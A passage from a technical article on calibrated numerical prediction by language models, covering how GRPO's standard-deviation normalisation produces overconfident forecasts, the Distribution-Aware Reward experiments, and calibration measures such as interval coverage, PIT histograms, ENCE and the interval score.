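| 12 | −2.33, −1.83, 4.17 | 2.95 | −0.79, −0.62, 1.41 |

An outcome of 12 lies outside the range of the predictions, so it is strong evidence that the model should give more high answers. Before dividing by the standard deviation, an outcome of 12 raises the probability of answering 8 25 times as strongly as an unsurprising outcome of 5 does. After the division, it does so only twice as strongly, because the standard deviation is about 12 times as large for an outcome of 12.

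A proper scoring rule depends on these differences in size. A model whose predictions are too narrow gains a little on the many outcomes near their centre and loses a lot on the few outside their range. The losses outweigh the gains only if the losses keep their full size. Dividing every group by its own standard deviation makes all outcomes count about equally.

With only two possible values, dividing by the standard deviation removes the whole benefit of the CRPS. In a group that contains both 0s and 10s, an outcome of 0 gives every 0 the same positive advantage and every 10 the same negative advantage. An outcome of 10 reverses the signs. After the division, each answer's advantage has the same size whichever outcome occurs. Because 0 is the more common outcome, training pushes the model toward answering 0, however rarely it already answers 10. The model ends up answering 0 every time,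 as it would with a reward for exact matches. This holds for any number of rollouts, ignoring the small constant that software adds to the standard deviation.

The problem should be milder for continuous outcomes. For a large group of predictions spread evenly over a range, an outcome at either end of the range has a quarter of the weight of an outcome in the middle. Outcomes beyond the range have the same weight as those at its ends. Once the predictions occupy a very narrow range, nearly all outcomes lie outside it and have equal weight, so training still pushes the predictions to spread out. The resulting distribution is too narrow but does not collapse to one value. The fair CRPS does not help, because it corrects the weight of the spread term and not the weights of the outcomes.

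### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied the same problem for models that state a probability instead of sampling a number. Each question has a yes-or-no answer that is partly random. In each rollout, the model gives a probability of yes, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. This reward is a strictly proper score and doesn't depend on the other rollouts.

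Dividing by the standard deviation can favor overconfident forecasts. Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.7, and half of the rollouts state 0.6 while the other half state 0.9. When the answer is yes, the forecast of 0.9 scores better by 0.41. When it is no, the forecast of 0.6 scores better by 1.39. On average 0.6 scores better, since 0.3 × 1.39 is more than 0.7 × 0.41. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal, so 0.9 does better on average because yes is more common. As the forecasts move toward 1, the scores vary even more when the answer is no, so the division shrinks the score differences for that answer more, which reinforces the overconfidence.

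Their first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was a simple table that learned, for each category, how often to state each of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, it stated 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above 0.5.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B read a gene's name and a description of a cell trait, then predicted whether suppressing the gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, would strongly affect the trait. Bereket and Leskovec took the answers from a large set of laboratory measurements and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training. Each prompt had four rollouts. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and the accuracy when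 a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes.

| Training method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Removing the division cut the calibration error on the genes to about an eighth of its value but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The division also made the models worse at ranking cases by probability. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher probability than a random negative one, was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it.

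Clipping had no meaningful effect on calibration in the simulation. Bereket and Leskovec made ten updates per batch instead of one and tried both a normal clipping threshold of 0.2 and an extreme one of 0.001. GRPO's calibration error stayed at 0.239, and the version without the division stayed at or below 0.005. They trained only with the logarithmic reward, but the estimated advantages for the Brier score showed the same bias toward overconfident forecasts.

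Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. They trained a model to search for news articles and then give a probability for each outcome of an event. For a large group of forecasts based on the same evidence, let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if k occurs. They prove that the division makes training aim at

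$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

instead of q(k), where ε is the small constant in the denominator. The two targets agree only if all the σₖ are equal. If the scores vary twice as much when the less likely outcome of a 70/30 question occurs, the target becomes about 82/18. The σₖ depend on the model's current forecasts, so this target moves during training.

Ye and colleagues prove that the distortion sharpens the forecast, making it overconfident, if the likelier outcomes have the smaller σₖ. In other cases it can flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. They also prove that centring alone is harmless in their setting, where it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K. This is consistent with the bias in DAR, because each of their rewards depends on a single forecast, whereas a DAR reward depends on the whole group.

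Their experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with 16 rollouts for each event and date. They trained the model with and without the division under each of two rewards, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Under both rewards, the division made both scores progressively worse, while the share of events for which the model's most likely outcome was correct stayed about the same. The damage was mostly to calibration, and the forecasts were too sharp. The theorem assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence. The effect appeared even though this assumption did not hold, since each rollout ran its own searches.

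Neither experiment sampled numbers or used the CRPS. But for a large group, a DAR reward also depends only on the prediction, the outcome and the model's current distribution, so the same reweighting applies. We don't know how strongly it affects DAR in practice, because Park and colleagues don't report results without the division.

### The case for keeping the division

Park and colleagues keep the division because it puts the rewards for all tasks on the same scale. Typical errors in their experiments were about a hundredth of a millisecond for running time and about 30,000 bytes for memory use. Without rescaling, the rewards for memory would be millions of times larger than those for running time, so a KL penalty with a fixed weight would be negligible for memory and dominant for running time. With the division, the same reward formula and KL weight of 0.001 worked on all five of their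 real-world datasets without tuning.

The division also evens out differences between inputs in one dataset. Without it, a program whose running time is uncertain by 100 milliseconds would dominate the training over one uncertain by 1 millisecond. But each input has only one recorded outcome, so a large standard deviation can mean either that a wide range of outcomes was plausible or that the recorded outcome was a surprise, and the division treats both cases the same way.

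Dividing by a number that does not depend on the outcome would keep the benefit without reducing the effect of surprising outcomes. One candidate is the standard deviation of all training targets in a dataset. Dividing by it makes milliseconds and bytes comparable, and leaves the optimum of the score unchanged because it multiplies every reward in the dataset by the same constant. However, it does not even out differences in scale between inputs within a dataset. Arabi et al. and Ye et al. omit the division, which is easier for them because their rewards are computed from probabilities and have the same scale for every question.

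### One recorded outcome per input

A more basic objection applies even with unlimited rollouts and no normalisation. Each training input has one fixed label y. For any two of the model's answers p and p′, the triangle inequality gives |p − p′| ≤ |p − y| + |p′ − y|. Averaging over the model's answers shows that the spread term of the CRPS cannot exceed the error term. The lowest possible score is therefore zero, and the model reaches it only by answering y every time. On the training set, DAR and a squared-error reward therefore have the same optimum, which has no spread.

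Park and colleagues accept this. They reply that the benefit of DAR lies in the course of training rather than its end point. While the model is still unsure, its answers vary anyway, and DAR rewards an answer that moves the group's centre toward the target or falls on a side of the target where the group has no answers. When answers fall on both sides, their errors partly cancel in the average used as the final prediction. They report that DAR raised the share of inputs with answers on both sides from 37.7% to 53.6%. As the predictions approach the target, the CRPS increasingly penalises the remaining spread.

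This reply explains how DAR could improve accuracy, but not why the uncertainty should be calibrated. Errors can cancel in an average whether or not the spread has the right width. If the spread serves only to help the model find the target, the reply gives no basis for how wide it should be on an unseen input.

As with cross-entropy, the model can learn calibrated spread for new inputs only from training labels it cannot memorise. Suppose the model cannot distinguish ten training inputs, seven labelled 0 and three labelled 10. It has to give all ten the same distribution, so its average CRPS over them is the expected CRPS for a target that is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. The 70/30 split minimises this, with a score of 2.1. The model gives a new input of the same kind the same split, which is the right forecast for it.

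If the model has enough capacity to tell the ten inputs apart, it can memorize each label and reach a training score of zero without learning how uncertain the labels are. On new inputs of this kind, it might answer 0 with certainty for 70% of them and 10 with certainty for the rest, regardless of the correct labels. Its expected CRPS on them would be 4.2, twice that of the model that could not tell the inputs apart.

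The gene experiment is evidence that training can stop short of this point. Each gene-trait pair had one recorded answer, and training made about 15 passes over the data. When the division by the standard deviation was removed, the model's probabilities for unseen genes were still well calibrated, with an error of 0.036. If the model had simply memorised the answers, nothing would have led it to state moderate probabilities for new genes. This evidence is indirect for DAR because the model expressed its uncertainty by stating a number rather than by varying its answers.

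DAR's training is similarly long. Park and colleagues trained for up to 300 steps with 256 inputs each, which is about 13 passes over the 6,000 training programs in each of their code datasets. They kept the version of the model that performed best on separate validation data. This guards against memorisation that harms predictions on new inputs, but the most accurate version may not be the best calibrated, because the average of a model's answers can keep improving after their spread has become too narrow. Choosing the version with the lowest fair CRPS on validation data would account for both the average and the spread, but the CRPS changes so little near its optimum that it would still be useful to check interval coverage separately.

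## How is the calibration of numerical predictions measured?

Researchers use several measures of calibration because each of them can give a good result to a poor forecast. An artificial example shows where they differ. Suppose that programs take 50 milliseconds on average, and that their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 ms for half of the programs and 3 ms for the other half. Four models predict the time of each program:

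- The correct model gives each program the right bell curve.
- The constant model gives every program the same distribution, namely that of all running times taken together.
- The narrow model gives bell curves with the right centre but half the right standard deviation.
- The single-number model has extra information that halves its errors, but it predicts one number with no spread.

The table gives the values these models would reach on a very large test set. Lower is better in the last four columns.

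| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Rank correlation of spread and error | Quantile calibration error | ENCE | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.13 |
| Constant | 90% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 1.19 |
| Narrow | 59% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1 | 12.5 | 1.22 |
| Single-number | 0% | undefined | 0.60 | infinite | 16.0 | 0.80 |

### Interval coverage

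Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. For n test inputs with outcomes yᵢ and intervals from lᵢ to uᵢ, it is

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}.$$

The coverage error is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals minus the nominal level. If 82 of 100 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, the error is −8 percentage points. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) keeps the sign, which shows whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. Many papers report only the absolute value. Even then, an error of more than 10 points at the 90% level must mean that coverage is too low, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. Measured coverage also varies by chance. For a perfectly calibrated model at the 90% level, its standard error is 3 points with 100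 test inputs and about 1 point with 1,000.

The constant model has perfect coverage, but its forecast contains no information about the individual program. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) makes this point about any forecast that repeats the overall distribution of outcomes. A model could even reach 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval for nine out of ten inputs and an empty interval for the tenth.

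Averages also hide errors that cancel. The constant model's intervals contain almost all the times of the steadier programs but only 80% of the others. The same thing happened when *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, Google's time-series model, on nine kinds of simulated data. The model's 80% intervals averaged between 80.2% and 83.4% coverage at every series length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. For forecasts over time, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) therefore also computes coverage within shorter windows and reports the worst result.

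### Calibration at every quantile

The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole distribution, while coverage at 90% checks only one interval. The PIT value is F(y), the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. With samples, it is the share of samples at or below the outcome. If a model's samples are 68, 70, 71, 73 and 78 milliseconds and the measured time is 72 milliseconds, the PIT value is 0.6.

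If a model is calibrated and the outcomes are continuous, the PIT values of many inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Distributions that are too narrow produce a U shape, because too many outcomes land in the tails. In the narrow model's histogram, each of the two outermost tenths holds 26% of the outcomes, and each of the two middle tenths holds 5%. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump, and a model that predicts too low produces a histogram that rises to the right. Language models often repeat a value, so the outcome may equal several samples. The evaluator then has to choose at random among the tied positions, because otherwise even a perfect model will get an uneven histogram.

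Kuleshov and colleagues turn the same information into a plot and a single number. For each of m chosen levels pⱼ, they compute the share p̂ⱼ of outcomes with a PIT value of at most pⱼ. A calibrated model has p̂ⱼ = pⱼ at every level, and the quantile calibration error is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2,$$

with all weights wⱼ equal to 1 in their experiments. For the narrow model, 26% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, which contributes 0.16² = 0.026. The nine levels from 10% to 90% add up to 0.11.

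Squaring makes moderate errors look small. With 12 rollouts, the distribution that DAR's centred objective favours has an error of 0.005 on these nine levels, although its 90% intervals cover only about 82% of outcomes. The sum also grows with the number of levels, so values from papers that use different levels are not comparable.

Like coverage, these measures pool all inputs, and the constant model again gets a perfect result. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives a more troubling example, in which the outcomes follow one fixed bell curve and the model's forecasts are heavy-tailed Cauchy distributions whose widths are drawn at random, regardless of the input. With a suitable choice of random widths, the PIT values are spread exactly evenly. A PIT histogram therefore cannot show that the differences in width are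 noise and give users no reason to trust narrow forecasts more than wide ones.

### Predicted spread and actual error

Levi and colleagues propose a definition that rules this case out. Among all inputs for which the model predicts a standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error should be σ². To test this, they sort the inputs by predicted spread and divide them into N bins of equal size. For each bin they compare the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV) with the RMSE of the predictions. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap:

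$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathrm{RMV}(j) - \mathrm{RMSE}(j)|}{\mathrm{RMV}(j)}.$$

Suppose the model predicts a spread of 1 ms in the first of two bins and has an RMSE of 2 ms there. In the second bin, both are 10 ms. The relative gaps are 1 and 0, so the ENCE, their average, is 0.5. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), a review, describes the ENCE and the quantile calibration error as the two most prominent adaptations of classification measures to regression.

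The constant model also has an ENCE of zero, because its single spread matches the average error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted spreads divided by their mean. It is 0 for the constant model and 0.5 for the correct one. A high value alone is weak evidence that the spreads are accurate, since random spreads also produce a high value.

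The ENCE ignores the shape of the distribution. For the earlier target that is either 0 or 10, a bell curve with the right mean and standard deviation counts as calibrated, although its shape is wrong. The measure is also asymmetric, because a bin's error is at most 1 when the predicted spreads are too wide but has no upper limit when they are too narrow.

Some papers report only the correlation between spread and error, or between their ranks. Neither depends on the scale of the spreads, so the narrow model in the table has the same rank correlation as the correct one. Even the correct model reaches only 0.51, because each error is a single random draw and a program with variable run times can happen to run close to its average. A low correlation may therefore reflect the data and not the model. Correlation is still useful for deciding which predictions to check first, since that requires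 only their order.

### Scores that include sharpness

The interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For an interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

At the 90% level, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. An interval from 60 to 80 ms scores 20 if the outcome is 72 ms and 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 if it is 85 ms. The best interval runs from the true 5% quantile to the true 95% quantile, by the same balance as in the pinball loss.

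The interval score distinguishes the correct model (8.3) from the constant one (10.5) because the correct model's intervals are narrower wherever they can be. It also prevents a misreading of coverage in *Foundation or Formula?*. On series with an abrupt change, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained at least 96.6% of outcomes, but only because they had become very wide. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide, contained 82.8% to 88.9% of outcomes, and had the best interval score at every series length.

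A single interval doesn't show how probability is distributed inside it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) evaluates forecasts of future events using seven quantiles, and combines the error of the median with the scores of the 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. This weighted interval score equals twice the average pinball loss at the seven quantiles, so it is a coarse version of the CRPS.

Like the CRPS, the interval score is in the same units as the target, so questions with large answers dominate its average. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) applies the formula to the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome, so the score depends on ratios. With natural logarithms, an interval whose upper bound is twice its lower bound adds 0.69 to the score, and an outcome at twice the upper bound adds another 13.9. This works only for positive quantities.

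The CRPS, the error term minus the spread term, scores the entire distribution and doesn't require choosing a level. But accuracy alone can produce a low CRPS. The single-number model in the last row of the table has by far the best CRPS, 0.80, despite zero coverage, because its gain in accuracy outweighs the missing spread. *exdqlm* (2026), which describes a statistics package, nevertheless treats a smaller CRPS as a sign of better calibration and greater sharpness. The interval score also mixes accuracy with calibration and sharpness, though at the 90% level it penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

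In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), three language models that could read text about the series had a lower CRPS, computed from ten samples per forecast, than three specialised time-series models. The language models' point forecasts were also more accurate, so we can't tell from the CRPS whether their spread was any better. We would need coverage or a PIT histogram to check that.

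### Reading quantiles off a few samples

A model that samples its answers does not output quantiles, so the evaluator has to estimate them from the samples. Park and colleagues draw 32 samples per input at test time, and estimating quantiles from 32 samples can by itself cause a coverage error of several percentage points.

If the outcome and the K samples come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the K + 1 gaps between the sorted samples, counting the two open ends. With 32 samples, the interval from the smallest to the largest covers 31/33, or 93.9%, of outcomes. The interval from the second smallest to the second largest covers 29/33, or 87.9%. Getting an interval with 90% coverage requires interpolating between these two.

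Common numerical software puts the 5% quantile at position 1 + 0.05(K − 1) in the sorted list, which is 2.55 for 32 samples. About 2.55/33, or 7.7%, of outcomes fall below that point and as many fall above the matching upper one. The nominal 90% interval of a perfectly calibrated model then covers only about 85%. The shortfall shrinks with more samples:

| Samples per input | Coverage of a perfect model's 90% interval with this rule |
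|---|---|
| 12 | about 76% |
| 32 | about 85% |
| 100 | about 88% |

Using position 0.05(K + 1) instead, which is 1.65 for 32 samples, brings the coverage close to 90%. This method needs at least 19 samples. With 12 samples, even the range from the smallest to the largest has a coverage of only 11/13, or 84.6%.

An alternative is to take the mean of the samples plus and minus 1.645 standard deviations. With 32 samples from a bell-shaped distribution, this interval has about 88% coverage. For distributions with two peaks or long tails, the coverage can be further from the target, and the error no longer vanishes as the number of samples grows.

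These figures are averages over inputs. For one input, the share of the model's distribution that lies between the second smallest and second largest of 32 samples has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. This noise averages out over a large test set, but it still affects someone who acts on a single prediction.

### Recalibration after training

Post-hoc recalibration corrects the spreads of a finished model without retraining it. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, studied neural networks that systematically underestimated their uncertainty, and multiplied all predicted standard deviations by one factor s. Levi and colleagues had proposed the same scaling and found that it worked as well as more complex methods. They choose the factor on held-out data by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.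 For predictions μᵢ with spreads σᵢ on n held-out inputs, the solution is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

If errors are typically twice as large as the predicted spreads, s is 2. The point predictions and the ranking of inputs by uncertainty don't change.

For the narrow model, s is 2 and the result is identical to the correct model. For the constant model, s is 1, so nothing changes. The factor cannot help the single-number model, because its spread is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any s.

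The factor also depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Suppose the error equals the predicted spread on 99 held-out inputs and is 100 times the predicted spread on one more. Then s² is about 101, and all intervals become ten times as wide. Coverage rises to nearly 100%, but the intervals are too wide to be useful for the other 99 inputs.

Park and colleagues recalibrated every method with the procedure of Laves and colleagues before measuring coverage, which limits what their coverage figures can show about the training. Recalibration removes any error in the overall width, so a low coverage error afterwards doesn't show that the sampled answers had the right spread. For example, multiplying the widths by 1.25 would remove the bias derived earlier, which makes DAR's ideal bell curve a fifth too narrow at K = 12. A low error also doesn't show that the spread varies sensibly from input to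 input, since a constant spread multiplied by a suitable factor can also cover 90%.

A high calibration error after recalibration is more informative, because it means that multiplying the spreads by a single factor could not correct them. In the memory-prediction task, the model trained with a squared-error reward had an average sampled standard deviation of 0.002 bytes and an average error of about 30,000 bytes. The factor would have to be in the millions, and any program for which all samples agreed would still get an interval of zero width. Coverage after recalibration can therefore reveal that the distribution has collapsed, but only coverage before recalibration can show whether training produced the right width.

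More flexible corrections make the calibration figure measured afterwards even less informative. Kuleshov and colleagues relabel the quantiles. If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, they treat it as the 80% quantile. Levi and colleagues show that this makes practically any forecast pass the quantile test, even one whose spreads are random. Conformal prediction, another correction, moves both ends of every interval outward by the same distance. The evaluator takes that distance from the sorted misses on held-out data. This guarantees at least the nominal coverage on average for new inputs of the same kind, even for the single-number model.

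This may be all that matters to a user with enough labelled data from the same source, because recalibration is easy. When a model has to predict a new kind of quantity, there is no such data, so the user can judge its uncertainty only from the raw spread of its predictions.

### How well models do without such training

QuantSightBench, published in April 2026, tests general-purpose models on 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. Qin and Andriushchenko generated the questions from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the documented knowledge cutoffs of the eleven models tested. In the main setting, the models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before stating a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval.

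No model reached 90%. The table gives the coverage of eight of them.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is large enough to make the order of neighbouring models uncertain but too small to explain the shortfall from 90%. Newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally did better than their predecessors, so models released since then may be closer to 90%.

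Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. All models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, where their estimates were less accurate. Their spreads would thus correlate positively with their errors, even though the intervals were too narrow overall.

Coverage also depended on the wording of the request and the amount of reasoning. When Qin and Andriushchenko did not specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. Three models that received background information instead of a search tool gave wider intervals when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%, but their coverage fell further short of the requested level. In the same setting, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, while GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount.

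Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a more extreme version of this with small models from 2024 and 2025. They asked the models for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the requested level was 90% and 64% when it was 99%, so the requested level had almost no effect. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it sees only part of its own distribution at a time, which would limit coverage however high the requested level. Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the nominal level, as its guarantee implies.

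They also built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, which are closer to the distribution of its repeated answers than a stated interval is. At the 90% level, coverage rose from 63% to 85%, but the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the penalty for width grew more than the penalty for misses fell. At the 99% level, coverage rose from 64% to 90%, and the interval score improved from 238 to 191.

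*Predictive Credit* (October 2026) also reports undercoverage. Its 80% forecast intervals for the results of experiments from OpenML, a repository for machine-learning data, covered between 45.8% and 53.5% of outcomes, depending on how much context the forecaster received. The fullest context made the intervals about 21% wider on average, but they covered 49.3% of outcomes, compared with 51.4% for a plain description.

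## What did the experiments with the Distribution-Aware Reward find?

Park and colleagues found that models trained with DAR predicted more accurately on all five real datasets than models trained with supervised fine-tuning or a squared-error reward. The spread of the DAR models' samples also predicted the size of their errors better. After recalibration, their 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes, but before it, the spread seems to have been several times too narrow. The evidence that DAR teaches a model which of its predictions are uncertain is therefore stronger than the evidence that it teaches the model how uncertain they are.

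### Tasks and baselines

| Task | Input | Quantity to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | a number x | a random value whose true distribution is known |
| KBSS | code that runs on a graphics processor | running time in milliseconds |
| APPS | a program | peak memory in bytes |
| ESOL | a molecule | solubility in water, on a log scale |
| FreeSolv | a molecule | energy change when it dissolves in water, in kcal/mol |
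| Lipo | a molecule | preference for an oily solvent over water, on a log scale |

The model's input for each molecule is a SMILES string, which represents atoms and bonds with letters and symbols. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. The molecular test sets use a scaffold split, which groups molecules by core structure so that the cores in the test set do not appear in training.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the real datasets and a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the synthetic task. They sampled 12 rollouts per input during training. At test time, they used the mean of 32 samples as the prediction and the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

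The two main baselines are supervised fine-tuning on the target string and GRPO with a squared-error reward for each rollout. All methods used the same batch size and number of steps. A third baseline is a value head on a frozen language model. The researchers also tested models without further training, giving them solved examples in the prompt (50 for molecules and 10 for code).

### Accuracy

The table gives the rank correlation between predictions and measurements for the code tasks (higher is better) and the RMSE for the molecular tasks (lower is better). Uni-Mol is a specialised chemistry model that uses a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

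| Method | KBSS | APPS | ESOL | FreeSolv | Lipo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.881 | 2.755 | 0.820 |
| Squared-error reward | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.878 | 2.561 | 0.822 |
| DAR | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.871 | 2.360 | 0.776 |
| Uni-Mol | – | – | 0.788 | 1.480 | 0.603 |

DAR's lead over the other language models is statistically significant on FreeSolv and Lipo but not on ESOL, where it is about 1%. The significance test resamples the test molecules, so it accounts for chance in the choice of molecules but not for differences between training runs. This matters most for FreeSolv, which has only about 640 molecules. If a tenth of them form the test set, as is usual, the FreeSolv result is based on about 65 predictions.

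The chemistry model Uni-Mol is still more accurate than DAR on all three datasets. Two older chemistry models, which read the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, are also more accurate than DAR on FreeSolv (with errors of about 2.08) and Lipo (about 0.7). On ESOL, DAR has a lower error (0.871) than either of them (0.877 and 1.050). Park and colleagues say that classical methods such as Gaussian processes and boosted trees often need fewer resources, are easier to train, and are better suited to inputs that already come as a table of features.

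Training made a much larger difference than the choice of reward. With 50 solved examples in the prompt and no training, Qwen3-4B had an error of 4.368 on FreeSolv, and a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family had an error of 4.160. LlaSMol, a language model tuned for chemistry, had an error of 7.150 without training on this dataset.

The squared-error baseline may understate what pointwise rewards can do. It did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on both code tasks. Park and colleagues take this reward from *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, where it improved the ranking of programs, but that work used ReMax instead of GRPO and started from a different model. A comparison with ReMax would show how much of DAR's lead comes from scoring the whole set.

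### The synthetic task

The synthetic task is the only one with a known true distribution, so it could have tested most directly whether DAR recovers it. For an input x, the outcome comes from one of two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ(x). It comes from the first with probability π(x), where

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.2x}}, \qquad \mu_1(x) = \frac{x}{3} + 1.2\sin(0.8x), \qquad \mu_2(x) = \frac{x}{3} - 1.2\cos(0.8x).$$

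The standard deviation varies with x between 0.12 and 0.40. The training data are 1,200 pairs with x between −6 and 6. The test data also include values outside this range.

At x = 0, the two curves are equally likely. One is centred on 0 and the other on −1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.19. The right forecast has two peaks, and its mean of −0.6 falls between them, where almost no outcomes occur. Averaging 32 samples would give nearly the same prediction for a model that reproduces both peaks as for one that always answers −0.6.

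Park and colleagues score this task only by the error and ranking of the averaged predictions, so their results don't distinguish these two models. According to the project page, *Distribution-Aware Reward*, DAR reached a rank correlation of 0.88, the highest of the language-model methods. Much of the ranking depends on the steady upward trend x/3, which a model can learn without learning either peak. The page also compares DAR with an ensemble of small networks that each output a bell curve, and describes the ensemble as having a stronger built-in fit to the task.

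DAR's RMSE on this task was 1.49. Under the task's formulas, a model with the correct mean everywhere would have an RMSE of at most about 0.40 if the test inputs are spread evenly over each range. Most of DAR's error therefore comes from wrong means rather than from the randomness of the outcomes. Wrong means are expected outside the training range, but the overall RMSE doesn't separate the error there from the error inside it. A test restricted to x between −6 and 6 could have compared the raw samples with the true distribution, without recalibration.

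### Spread of the raw samples

The table gives the average standard deviation of the samples before recalibration, in the units of each task.

| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| APPS | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 |
| ESOL | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 |
| FreeSolv | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Lipo | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 |

The squared-error reward made the answers collapse toward a single value, as the theory predicts. The collapse was clearest on APPS, where the standard deviation across 32 samples averaged 0.002 bytes. If the model writes whole numbers of bytes, one sample that is off by a single byte gives a standard deviation of 0.17, so all 32 samples were identical for about 99% of programs. The collapse was far less complete on ESOL, where the spread was close to that of supervised fine-tuning.

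DAR kept more spread than the squared-error reward on every dataset, but less than supervised fine-tuning on four of the five. Some of that reduction was probably useful. After supervised fine-tuning on APPS, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the samples) was about half the standard deviation, compared with 1.35 times for a bell curve. This suggests a few extreme answers caused much of the spread. Under DAR, the two measures were about equal, so the samples had fewer extreme values.

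Park and colleagues also report that DAR's samples were less skewed. Less skew isn't an improvement in itself, because errors in predicted memory use may really be skewed.

ESOL is the exception, with a wider spread under DAR than under supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the same value, 0.171, for the supervised model's standard deviation, interquartile range and skewness on ESOL, and at least one of these may be a copying error.

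### Were the samples wide enough?

For a calibrated model, the RMSE should be close to the typical spread of its samples. Dividing the reported RMSE by the average standard deviation gives a rough check on the raw width:

| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| FreeSolv | 8.7 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Lipo | 3.7 | 14.7 | 6.1 |

All three methods appear strongly overconfident. A calibrated model can have a ratio above 1 if its spreads differ a lot between molecules, because the molecules with the largest spreads then have errors that dominate the RMSE. But a calibrated model would reach even the ratio of 3.4 only if the standard deviation of its spreads were more than three times their mean.

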